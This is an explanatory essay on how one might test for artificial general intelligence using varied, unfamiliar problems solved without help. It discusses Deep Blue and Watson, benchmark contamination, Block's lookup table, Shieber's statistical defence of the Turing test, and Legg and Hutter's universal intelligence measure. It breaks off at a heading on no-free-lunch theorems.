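# Testing for Artificial General Intelligence with Varied Problems Solved Unaided

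## Narrow AI, general AI and the idea of an unaided test

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can solve, or learn to solve, problems across the range that humans can. Definitions differ in detail, and an observer cannot recognise such a system from a definition alone. One long-standing proposal is to give a system problems from many domains, including kinds of problem its makers never prepared it for, and see whether it solves them without help. A domain here is a family of problems that draw on the same knowledge and methods, such as calculus, cooking or conversation.

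A narrow AI system is competent at the tasks its makers built or tuned it for, but cannot take up others by itself. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter of a 2007 book, makes much the same distinction between narrow and general AI. It describes narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis. It describes AGI as a program that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains", controls itself autonomously, and has worries and feelings of its own. The unaided test checks for more or less what this definition requires, except for the worries and feelings, which a test of problem solving leaves out.

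### Deep Blue and Watson

The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before. Its co-creator Murray Campbell recalled in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that, between the two matches, the team doubled the size of the machine and put much more knowledge about good and bad positions into its special-purpose hardware, which included 480 custom chess chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credited the win to those chips, massive parallel search, a complex evaluation function (a formula that rates how promising a position is) and a database of grandmaster games.

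Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue "cannot even play checkers, let alone drive a car". They compared such programs to bees, which build hives but can't learn to build dams, and beavers, which build dams but can't learn to build hives. A human can learn to do both by watching. Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, said that engineers would have to build a new system if the rules of chess changed even a little.

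Deep Blue also won partly because it was narrow. Peter Voss argued in the Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence* that, all else being equal, it would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to direct air traffic and diagnose patients. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) gave the credit to the research team, "with the help of a powerful computer", because so much of the chess knowledge came from people. I'd qualify that only slightly. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, the programmers were not world champions and could not predict the machine's individual moves, so they cannot simply have written down the winning moves in advance.

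IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, looks broader because the show's questions range from history and science to puns. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports 2,500 distinct types of answer, such as a country, a film or a chess manoeuvre, in a sample of 20,000 clues. However, nearly all the clues have the same form: a line or two of text, to be answered with a name or short phrase.

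IBM and the show's producers also agreed to leave out questions that relied on pictures or sound, and questions that needed the host to explain how to solve them. In one category of the second kind, contestants are told that a word consists of two postal abbreviations and must name the states, so the answer to the clue "Vain" is Virginia and Indiana. Human contestants play by such a rule after hearing it once, which Watson never had to do.

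It also could not move to another line of work by itself. It could not play chess or even tic-tac-toe, as The Conversation's *To create a super intelligent machine start with an equation* pointed out. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) noted that a move into insurance or call centres would take significant reprogramming and human scoring of data, and compared this to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task. According to slides hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, people adapted it to medicine by adding medical texts, sample questions with correct answers, and new analysis components specialised for the field.

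### How people test a modern model

The systems now being tested are built differently. A large language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the numbers so that the network predicts the data better. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Nobody writes the rules of chess or tax law into the model by hand. After training, the numbers normally stay fixed, and users steer the model through the prompt, which is the text and sometimes images they give it, such as a question, instructions or a few worked examples.

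A model by itself only produces output. To work through a long task, it needs a harness, the software that gives it the problem and tools, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a separate term, "evaluation harness", for the system that assigns tasks and grades the results.

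The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. In a programming benchmark, a problem might be a fault in real software, and the grader might be a set of automatic checks that the repaired program must pass. Other graders are people, or a second model with written criteria. Since a model's output varies from run to run, testers often give it several attempts at each problem, and the score then depends heavily on how many attempts must succeed. A system that succeeds on three attempts in four will solve about 42% of problems if all of three attempts must succeed, but about 98% if one success in three is enough.

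So a score never measures the model alone. Anthropic states that a test of an agent (a model that acts over many steps) evaluates the model and the harness working together. This matters little to someone who wants to buy or use the agent, but it is a serious complication for someone who wants to know what the model can do unaided, because people may have written a large part of the solution into the harness.

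### Ordinary narrow evaluation

Watson's development shows how a narrow system is evaluated when there is one known task and a numerical target. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that a champion-level system had to answer about 70% of the questions, each in three seconds or less, and get more than 80% of those answers right.

*AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes how the team developed Watson. Engineers trained the statistical parts of the system and ran it on test questions. Experts checked the answer key, since Watson sometimes found correct answers that were missing from it. Researchers then sorted the errors into classes, estimated how much fixing each class would raise the total score, and wrote new algorithms for the classes worth fixing. The team added whatever raised the score to the next version and repeated the cycle until the system met its targets. More than two dozen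 people worked this way on over 100 core components.

None of this was cheating, because the team kept training and test questions strictly separate and held back a "blind" set that its own members had not seen. Those particular clues were new to Watson, but they were still Jeopardy clues, the kind of problem that every component was built to handle. Ferrucci and Brown wrote that adapting Watson to new domains "requires inventing new technologies", and researchers had to do that inventing.

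Hernández-Orallo puts the general scheme into a formula. Call the system π, the set of problems M, and the system's performance on a single problem R(π, μ). The overall result is then the average

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over every problem μ in M, p(μ) is the weight of that problem, and E marks an expected value, because performance can vary between runs. The evaluator chooses M, R and p. No term in the formula records how the system came by its performance: whether it worked the answer out, whether an engineer built the answer in, or how many people spent how many years preparing it.

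For most purposes that omission is harmless. Hernández-Orallo thinks task-by-task evaluation suits applications in engineering and medicine, where it is enough that the system does the task well. The omission becomes a problem when someone reads the result as a measure of intelligence. For general systems he wants "ability-oriented evaluation", which tests for capacities such as reasoning or learning that serve across many tasks, including ones the system has not met. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adopts this distinction directly.

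### Efficient cross-domain optimization and the Kludge AI

In two short essays from 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), usefully described what a system needs, beyond a long list of good scores, to count as general. He wrote them partly to answer experts who refused to discuss human-level AI because nobody had defined it. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) replies that precise definitions tend to come late in a field's history. Engineers, for example, made decades of progress on self-driving cars without settling whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as one.

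Muehlhauser's working definition starts from one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He calls this ability optimization power and divides it by the resources used, because if two agents achieve their goals equally well, the one that uses far fewer resources seems more intelligent. Intelligence is then "efficient cross-domain optimization". (François Chollet later based a definition on a different kind of efficiency, how little experience a system needs in order to learn.) Muehlhauser admits that his definition is vague. Measuring intelligence this way would require agreement on a range of goals and environments, and he only sketches how to choose one.

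The second essay, MIRI's *What is AGI?*, describes a "Kludge AI" that would fail the definition. This system would combine many of the best narrow programs and be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Muehlhauser concedes that a typical person is similar, doing a few things far better than average and most things badly. He also grants that, with more hardware, the system would probably improve at many tasks at once, much as a person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. In his view, it would still lack general intelligence because it would not necessarily be able to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary environments, or to transfer what it had learned in one domain to another.

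I find this persuasive, though it gives Muehlhauser fewer grounds for rejecting the Kludge AI than he may have noticed. He defines intelligence by performance that an outsider can measure and says that the inner workings do not matter, so he cannot disqualify the Kludge AI for being a bundle of programs. It has to fail at something, and it will not fail at the tasks those programs cover, so the test needs a task that none of them covers. Hernández-Orallo calls the same trick a "big switch". A robot that recognises whether it is looking at a chess board or a bridge table and starts the matching program will play both games well, but it will have no program to run for a third game.

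### The three requirements

The proposal for an unaided test on varied problems comes down to three requirements:

- **The problems are varied.** They come from many domains, so that one specialised skill cannot carry the whole test. Narrow evaluation can ignore variety, because it asks how well a system does one job.
- **The problems are new to the system.** They are of kinds that its makers did not build or train it for, which is a stronger condition than fresh examples of a familiar kind. A narrow system will face the familiar kind in use, so its evaluators have no reason to test it on anything else.
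- **No one helps.** The solution comes from the system under test, without contributions from other people or systems. Narrow evaluation allows such contributions, because a customer who wants a job done has no reason to care whose ideas went into it.

The test needs all three requirements, because a system without general intelligence could pass if any one were dropped. If the problems are varied but familiar, the Kludge AI can pass. If they are new but all of one type, a flexible specialist can pass. If people may help, they can write the missing program once they have seen the problem.

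Parts of the idea of an unaided test were around well before modern language models. Adams and colleagues' first requirement for AGI was that new tasks should not require reprogramming. A system might change its own structure dramatically as it developed, but it had to do so without a programmer. Hernández-Orallo suggested redefining the aim of AI as making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Muehlhauser's essay collects more concrete tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's house or doing jobs people are paid to do.

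The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, came close to a working version of an unaided test. Programs receive the rules of a game only when play starts and must then play without human intervention. Some of the games are new for the competition, so a team cannot easily specialise in advance. The competition goes a long way towards testing programs on new problems without help, but it falls short on variety because every problem is a game written in one formal language. Hernández-Orallo judged that many programs that play well in it would be helpless at the Atari video games that other researchers used as a test.

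The ban on help needs the most care, because hardly anyone who proposed AGI imagined a system that learns alone. Pennachin and Goertzel expected it to learn from teachers. Adams and colleagues distinguished educating a system from reprogramming it, and objected only to the need for reprogramming. The difference was clear for Watson, because reprogramming it meant engineers writing new components. It is less clear for a language model, because training on new material changes the same parameters whether one calls that education or reprogramming.

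## Why a high score does not by itself show general intelligence

When a machine does well on a demanding test, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. People who do well on this test are generally intelligent.
2. The machine does well on this test.
3. So the machine is generally intelligent.

The opening premise covers only people, so the conclusion does not follow. It would follow if *anything* that did well on the test were generally intelligent. That is a much bigger claim, and the evidence for the premise comes entirely from people.

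### Why such tests work on people

Intelligence tests began in the early twentieth century, when the Paris school system asked Alfred Binet to find a way to identify pupils who would need help, as Roitblat (2025) recounts in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. Binet and Théodore Simon could not measure intelligence directly, so they looked for signs of it, such as language skills, memory and the ability to follow directions. Later testers added vocabulary, which is easy to score and has some relation to general intelligence.

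Vocabulary is a sign of intelligence in people probably because children learn most words by hearing or reading them and working out what they mean. A child who is good at working things out therefore tends to learn more words. A language model's designers choose its vocabulary, so the size of that vocabulary doesn't show what the model can work out.

Human limits on memory and practice also matter. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raise a student's score on the SAT, the American university entrance test, by 115 points. After that practice, the student still has to work out most of the answers during the test. A language model's training data contain far more practice material and past tests than anyone could memorise in 20 hours.

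Even among people, the link between score and intelligence depends on testers' assumptions. An English vocabulary test would badly underrate the intelligence of a child who grew up speaking Spanish. Testers also assume that a person has human intelligence and measure only how much. Roitblat points out that whether a machine has any intelligence at all is an open question.

### Armstrong's school inspector

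A high score may not show general intelligence in people either, if someone has prepared them only for the test. Stuart Armstrong based an argument on this in *The flawed Turing test* (2013). In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong was willing to bet that the first machine to pass would not be intelligent.

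His reason was Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. Armstrong imagines a school inspector who has to judge the all-round education of some 14-year-olds. They discuss the factions of the French Revolution intelligently, quickly answer questions about prime numbers and play passable pieces from *The Magic Flute*. Then the inspector learns that the principal had expected these questions, and that for three years the school has taught only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. The pupils do have the skills they showed, but the inspector no longer has grounds for thinking that they know any geography.

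Armstrong asks the reader to imagine that nobody had ever heard of the Turing test, and that someone built an AI to track rats across a city. If this system passed the test, Armstrong would conclude that it was very likely intelligent. Its makers had no reason to give it conversational tricks, so its ability to converse must have come from something more general. In the real world, nearly everyone in the field knows the test, and Armstrong expected the first machines to pass it to be systems designed to do so.

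In the discussion under the post, Armstrong gave a second example, in which someone copies a particular human brain into a computer and the copy passes. The makers were aiming at an accurate copy, and it's hard to imagine a badly flawed one that still converses like a person, so the pass is good evidence that the copying worked. A pass by a program that its makers had tuned for the test would need much more support.

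Language models fall between the rat tracker and the purpose-built chatbot. Their basic training is to predict text written mostly by people, which is much closer to imitating a person in conversation than tracking rats is. Their fluent conversation is therefore weak evidence of any broader ability. However, models that can also repair faulty software do not closely match the "super-chatterbots" Armstrong expected, which could only chatter and whose plans would sound good but fail.

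### Inferring the method from the success

Roitblat makes a related objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. The usual reasoning is that a generally intelligent system would pass the test, this system passed, and so this system is generally intelligent. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Just as we can't tell who took the cookies from the fact that they are missing, to use Roitblat's example, we can't tell from a pass whether the test taker knew the answers or just had the answer key.

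A program might score well on WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, without reasoning as a person would. The questions are based on an older set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns. In one of those puzzles, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the reader has to decide who "they" are. A person uses knowledge of councils and protests, but a program might choose the councillors because "feared" appears more often near "councillors" than near "demonstrators" in its training text. Roitblat notes that ten models score above 85% on WinoGrande, and that the scores do not show which method any of them used.

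Sometimes the method is on record. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees two groups of six drawings and must say what feature all the drawings in one group share and all those in the other lack. The feature could be almost anything visual. Roitblat describes how a researcher named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to solve a version of these problems in 2018. Kharagorgiev first trained the network on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units, and then replaced the open question with a choice between two pictures. The network did a passable job, but Kharagorgiev had already done the hard part, which was to turn an open-ended problem into a closed one. (Roitblat calls a model's dependence on such human contributions "anthropogenic debt".)

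Roitblat's objection is only as strong as the rival explanations for a machine's success. Success can be evidence about its cause, since most of science and medicine depends on reasoning from effects to causes. A doctor who infers measles from a rash reasons this way and is often right, but needs some reason to think that other causes are less likely.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block supplied the most extreme rival explanation. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), considers a typed conversation that lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block supposes that a very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's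 imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then needs only a simple search:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types a reply, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine keeps replying sensibly to whatever the judge types until the hour is up. Yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

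Block uses the example of a pun to argue that this is not true of every machine people build. If the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be different, because its builders would have made it intelligent without thinking of its answers for it.

Block also imagines a man named Jones who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once. Jones moves first in one game and second in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who learned this would stop taking the games as evidence of Jones's talent, even though the moves were the same.

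Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. A machine can meet this condition without thinking as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out only some kinds of processing, including looking up somebody else's answer.

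### Evidence that falls short of proof

Defenders of such tests can accept all this and reply that a pass was never meant as proof. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the philosopher James Moor, who read Turing's game as an inductive test in which passing a rigorous version would be good evidence that a machine was intelligent. Later discoveries could outweigh that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Moor's example of discovering that a hidden human was running the machine by remote control. The entry adds that a pass is stronger evidence when the sessions are long and numerous and the judges are skilled.

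This reply is correct, but it leaves open how strong the evidence is. That depends on how often a system *without* general intelligence would pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a system is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would pass 90% of the time. Suppose also that its makers built it for the test, and that such systems pass 60% of the time even when they lack general intelligence. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance after a pass is

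(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%

so the pass has taught the observer almost nothing. For the rat tracker, the chance of passing without general intelligence might be one in a thousand. Replacing 0.6 with 0.001 gives about 90%. The observer might reasonably start with a lower figure for a rat tracker, but the pass would still multiply the odds by 900 instead of by 1.5.

Armstrong can accept all of this, having said that the matter is one of degree. The disagreement would then be about how easily a system could pass the test without general intelligence.

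### Free questioning

A lookup table seems a hopeless way to pass a test in which the judge may ask anything, and a reader who replied to Armstrong argued that this made Turing's design clever. The Turing test has no curriculum, so nobody can teach to it. It also has no pass mark, because a human answers the same questions and sets the standard. Follow-up questions make preparation harder still. The reader suggested asking which is heavier, a big toe or a Boeing 747, then which is heavier, a symphony or a sonnet, and then which of those two questions was more metaphorical. Programmers could store answers to many questions like the first two, but the third depends on both, so covering every pair would square the number of entries they need.

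Block estimated that 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences could form 10^1500 conversations of 100 sentences each, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He suggested that programmers might shrink the task by using Basic English, which has only 850 words, but the lookup table would still be far too large. *GAZP vs. GLUT* puts it at 7.6 × 10^585 entries (850^200) for conversations of 20 ten-word remarks.

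In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends the Turing test with a statistical argument. A judge sees only a sample of a machine's replies, but a random sample is strong evidence about the rest. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a judge passes it only if at least three-quarters of the sampled ones go well. After k conversations, the chance of passing it by mistake is below about e^(−k/16), or roughly one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10^27 for 1,000.

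A machine that keeps passing can almost certainly handle a large share of all possible conversations, including untried ones. If it relied on memorised replies, it would have to store replies for that whole share, and the storage needed doubles with every additional bit of conversation. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could hold 10^200 bits, or about 2^670, which limits the stored conversations to about 670 bits each. English carries about five bits per word, so that is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

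*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounted for the time signals take to cross a very large memory, which lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius, with a more ordinary storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. Shieber remarked in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a test that short is not a Turing test.

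Block's answer to this kind of argument was that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and even a machine that could exist only in some other universe can refute such a claim. Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable and that a pass therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But Shieber's result seems much more useful than Block's for assessing an actual machine, because it rules out one rival explanation for a pass.

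The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ruling out a giant table does not rule out every way of merely simulating intelligence, and Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument. Block himself mentioned a design that combines a small table with conversational tricks. In a long test, it might do as well as the many people who ramble or get bored.

The calculation also requires that the judge chooses questions freely. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine handles well. The transcript looks convincing to outsiders, although the participants know it proves nothing.

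Most modern tests of AI use set questions rather than free conversation. A lookup table for a benchmark of 1,000 questions needs only 1,000 entries, which any phone could store, and the questions are often public.

### If only behaviour matters

Some people deny that a system's inner workings matter to whether it is intelligent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a behaviourist view that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. Shieber shows the appeal of such views by comparing intelligence to fluency in Italian. It would be silly to suggest that someone who had conversed in perfect Italian for an hour was only pretending to be fluent. Armstrong also disagreed with Block on this point, saying in the discussion under the post that a giant lookup table might well be intelligent, provided it had general skills, such as making long-term plans that worked.

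This reply is fairly persuasive when the aim is to recognise AGI. AGI is defined by what a system can do, and if Block's machine could do everything the definition requires, most people who want to know whether AGI exists would not care that it worked by lookup.

However, the reply does not justify inferring general intelligence from a high score. A student who has memorised good answers to the 50 questions in an Italian oral exam behaves in the exam just as a fluent speaker would. A behaviourist can still say that the student isn't fluent, because the student couldn't answer a 51st question. The behaviour that matters includes answers to questions the examiner hasn't asked. Knowing how the student produced the answers is useful even to a behaviourist, because it helps to predict the answers to other questions.

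### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It is a routine danger because it can turn a system into a partial lookup table without anyone intending it. Developers gather huge amounts of training text from the web, which contains benchmarks and their answers. Roitblat expects that once someone has described a benchmark publicly, the training data of later models will probably include it.

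A small calculation shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose a model can solve 40% of problems of a certain kind, and has memorised the answers to half the questions on a particular test. It will get all of the memorised half right and 40% of the rest, for a score of 70%. In general, if a is the share of problems that the model can solve and c is the share of answers that it has memorised,

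score = c + (1 − c) × a

A tester cannot tell from a score of 70% alone what share of the answers the model had memorized, or how often it solves questions it has not seen. Suppose the tester writes new questions of equal difficulty and the model gets 40% of those. If it gets every memorized question right, the memorized share of the original test is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or one half. In practice this estimate is rough, because a model may half-remember an answer and the new questions may be slightly harder or easier than the old ones.

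Keeping test data out of training is a basic rule of data science. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) lists several ways people break it. Some build training sets aimed at a particular benchmark, some make programming mistakes, and others query the test data so many times that the test is no longer fair.

Testers usually guard against memorised answers by keeping the questions secret, writing new ones, or altering old ones. Secrecy works best when few people see the questions and each system gets few attempts, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. Altering a question, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem, catches a model that has memorised the answer but not one that has memorised the method for that type of problem.

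Hawkins recommends out-of-time testing, a strict form of freshness in which all the training data must be older than what the system has to produce. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier researchers' work and needed no laboratory experiments. A tester would train a system only on material from before that paper, give it the paper's references and see whether it came up with something equivalent. This test would be demanding, and also expensive because it would require training a model specially. Hawkins also suggests removing a whole subject from the training text in one language, then asking the system to write a textbook on it in that language. Success would show that the system could transfer knowledge from one language to another.

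Most of these defences, however, supply only new questions of a familiar kind. Armstrong's pupils would do very well on secret, new questions about the French Revolution. Training can also make a type of problem familiar without revealing any test questions. For instance, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 model contained signs of data from ARC, a series of abstract puzzle tests. Armstrong therefore wanted testers not only to keep questions secret but also to change what they measure, in ways the designers had not planned for. He suggested making a chatbot do calculus, a calculus program compose music and a music program chat.

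### Evaluating tasks and evaluating abilities

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes task-oriented evaluation from ability-oriented evaluation, which looks for capacities that carry over to other tasks. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) explains that task-oriented evaluation is far more common and includes human judgements of AI performance, comparisons on benchmarks, and games such as chess and Go. Human intelligence tests are ability-oriented. The three-step argument at the start of this section treats a task-oriented result as an ability-oriented one.

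Like Hernández-Orallo, Roitblat accepts benchmarks when the task itself is the goal. Hawkins would go further and base AGI evaluation on competence at real work, because he argues that artificial tasks based on our intuitions about intelligence have a poor record. But he also insists on testing systems beyond their training data, so his evaluation is also meant to reveal more than success at its own tasks.

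Long experience has shown which test scores go together in people, but testers of machines need another reason to believe that a given problem calls for a general ability. Algorithmic information theory offers one, by measuring the complexity of something as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In principle, a problem's complexity then does not depend on who is trying to solve it, but no general procedure can find that shortest length.

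Venkatasubramanian and colleagues propose a more practical measure they call generalization difficulty, which is how much a task differs from the tasks a system trained on. Correct answers to less familiar problems would then count for more. Testers need to know what was in the training data to calculate it, but the companies that make the leading models rarely publish that.

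## What counts as a varied set of problems

An unaided test needs problems from many domains, so the tester has to decide when two problems belong to different domains. The difference is a matter of degree, since most problems share some knowledge or methods.

How different two problems are depends partly on who or what is solving them. In both chess and checkers, two players take turns on the same board, and a good player looks several moves ahead. The games differ in how the pieces move and in what makes a position strong, but a person who plays chess well can pick up checkers quickly. Deep Blue could not play checkers at all, so the two games were much further apart for it than for a human chess player.

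A test with one section on calculus and another on physics tests calculus twice, because physics problems also require it. To work out how far a braking car travels, for example, a student turns the situation into an equation and then uses calculus to solve it. Most calculus exercises, however, need no physics.

A video game's pictures don't always show what kind of thinking it requires. A game about steering a ship between rocks and one about steering a mouse between cats may be the same game with different pictures. Two games with identical pictures may also require quite different thinking, if the player of one has to discover that touching a wall reverses gravity.

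People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If a tester put two problems in the same domain whenever the same people did well at both, nearly all problems would be in one domain.

### Comparing the lengths of programs

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, used a more practical criterion when it built a set of new video games for testing AI. Its designers judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. With L for the length of a program, games A and B are too alike if

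L(A and B) ≤ ½ × (L(A) + L(B))

This measures similarity because a programmer writes a shared method only once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a routine for looking ahead takes 600 lines, the rest of a chess program 500 and the rest of a checkers program 300. Two separate programs take 2,000 lines and a combined one takes 1,400, which is 30% shorter, so the games are different enough. If a physics program takes 1,000 lines, 400 of which do calculus, it can replace a separate 400-line calculus program. That saves 400 of 1,400 lines, or 29%, so these two subjects are also different enough.

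The criterion is lenient. Even when two games are identical, using one program for both saves only half the combined length. Any program that solves both games also solves each alone, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, the criterion rejects only duplicates. In practice it will reject somewhat more, because programmers rarely find the shortest program and one general method may replace two clumsy special ones. A stricter tester could reject any pair for which a shared program saves 25%, which would make chess and checkers one domain. There is no obvious reason to prefer one cut-off to the other.

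### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

A tester could avoid drawing such lines by including every problem. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) does this in theory. Their informal definition of intelligence, which Muehlhauser later borrowed, refers to a "wide range of environments", and they made that range as wide as they could.

In their framework, an agent and an environment interact in cycles. The agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and then chooses an action. In chess, the observation is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward comes with a win. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't assume that every machine understands instructions, just as people who test animals guide them with food. Their measure is

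Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its universal intelligence.
- **μ** is one environment, complete with its rules and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
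- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

This is a case of Hernández-Orallo's general formula for evaluation, with all computable problems as the set M and 2^(−K(μ)) as the weights p.

Unequal weights are unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple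 patterns will do well on average in environments weighted this way.

The measure ranks narrow systems sensibly. Deep Blue would earn a high reward in chess and very little anywhere else, so its total would be tiny. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward. This learner would play chess very badly, but it would learn simple regularities in a huge number of environments, so it would score higher than Deep Blue.

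However, the weights leave much less variety than the size of E suggests. Nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points this out and calls it a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the total, or about one part in 10^301. Most of what people would want to see in an AGI is probably more complex than chess. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether humans, whose brains are quite specialised, would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

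*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for their weights.

### Why nobody can compute it

To find K(μ), someone would have to check that no program shorter than the shortest one known describes the same environment. Some of those shorter programs run for a very long time and others run forever. No general method can tell which is which, so the search may never end. A programmer who finds a short description proves that K(μ) is at most the length of that description, but can't in general prove that no shorter one exists.

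Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition, not a test. They suggested that testers could generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and replace K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and agreed that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

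A simpler relative of the measure, the C-Test, did become a working test. Hernández-Orallo had proposed it earlier, and it asks people to continue letter sequences whose complexity has been calculated. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. A harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a series that goes forwards with one that goes backwards. People have taken the test, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the test taker only watches and predicts, whereas succeeding in the world also requires acting. The problems are also all of one type, a weakness the test shares with General Game Playing.

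### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A computer with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another may need thousands. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given a translation program, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of that program. This is harmless for many purposes, but the weights are powers of two, so a 100-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

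Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much damage this can do. Take any fixed way of behaving that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing. Now imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but in which all rewards stop forever as soon as it does anything else. On a suitably designed reference machine, this environment has a very short description and therefore receives most of the weight. Doing nothing then scores almost as high as any agent can. By a similar trick, AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. (Marcus Hutter thus helped to write both the definition and the most damaging criticism of it.)

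Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would let testers exclude such contrived ones. Requiring a machine that some standard computer can imitate with a short program doesn't solve the problem because, as Leike and Hutter note, the choice of standard computer is just as arbitrary. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, which may well be true.

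Even a measure that includes every computable problem depends on someone deciding which problems matter most. That decision is easier to see when a tester writes a list of domains.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

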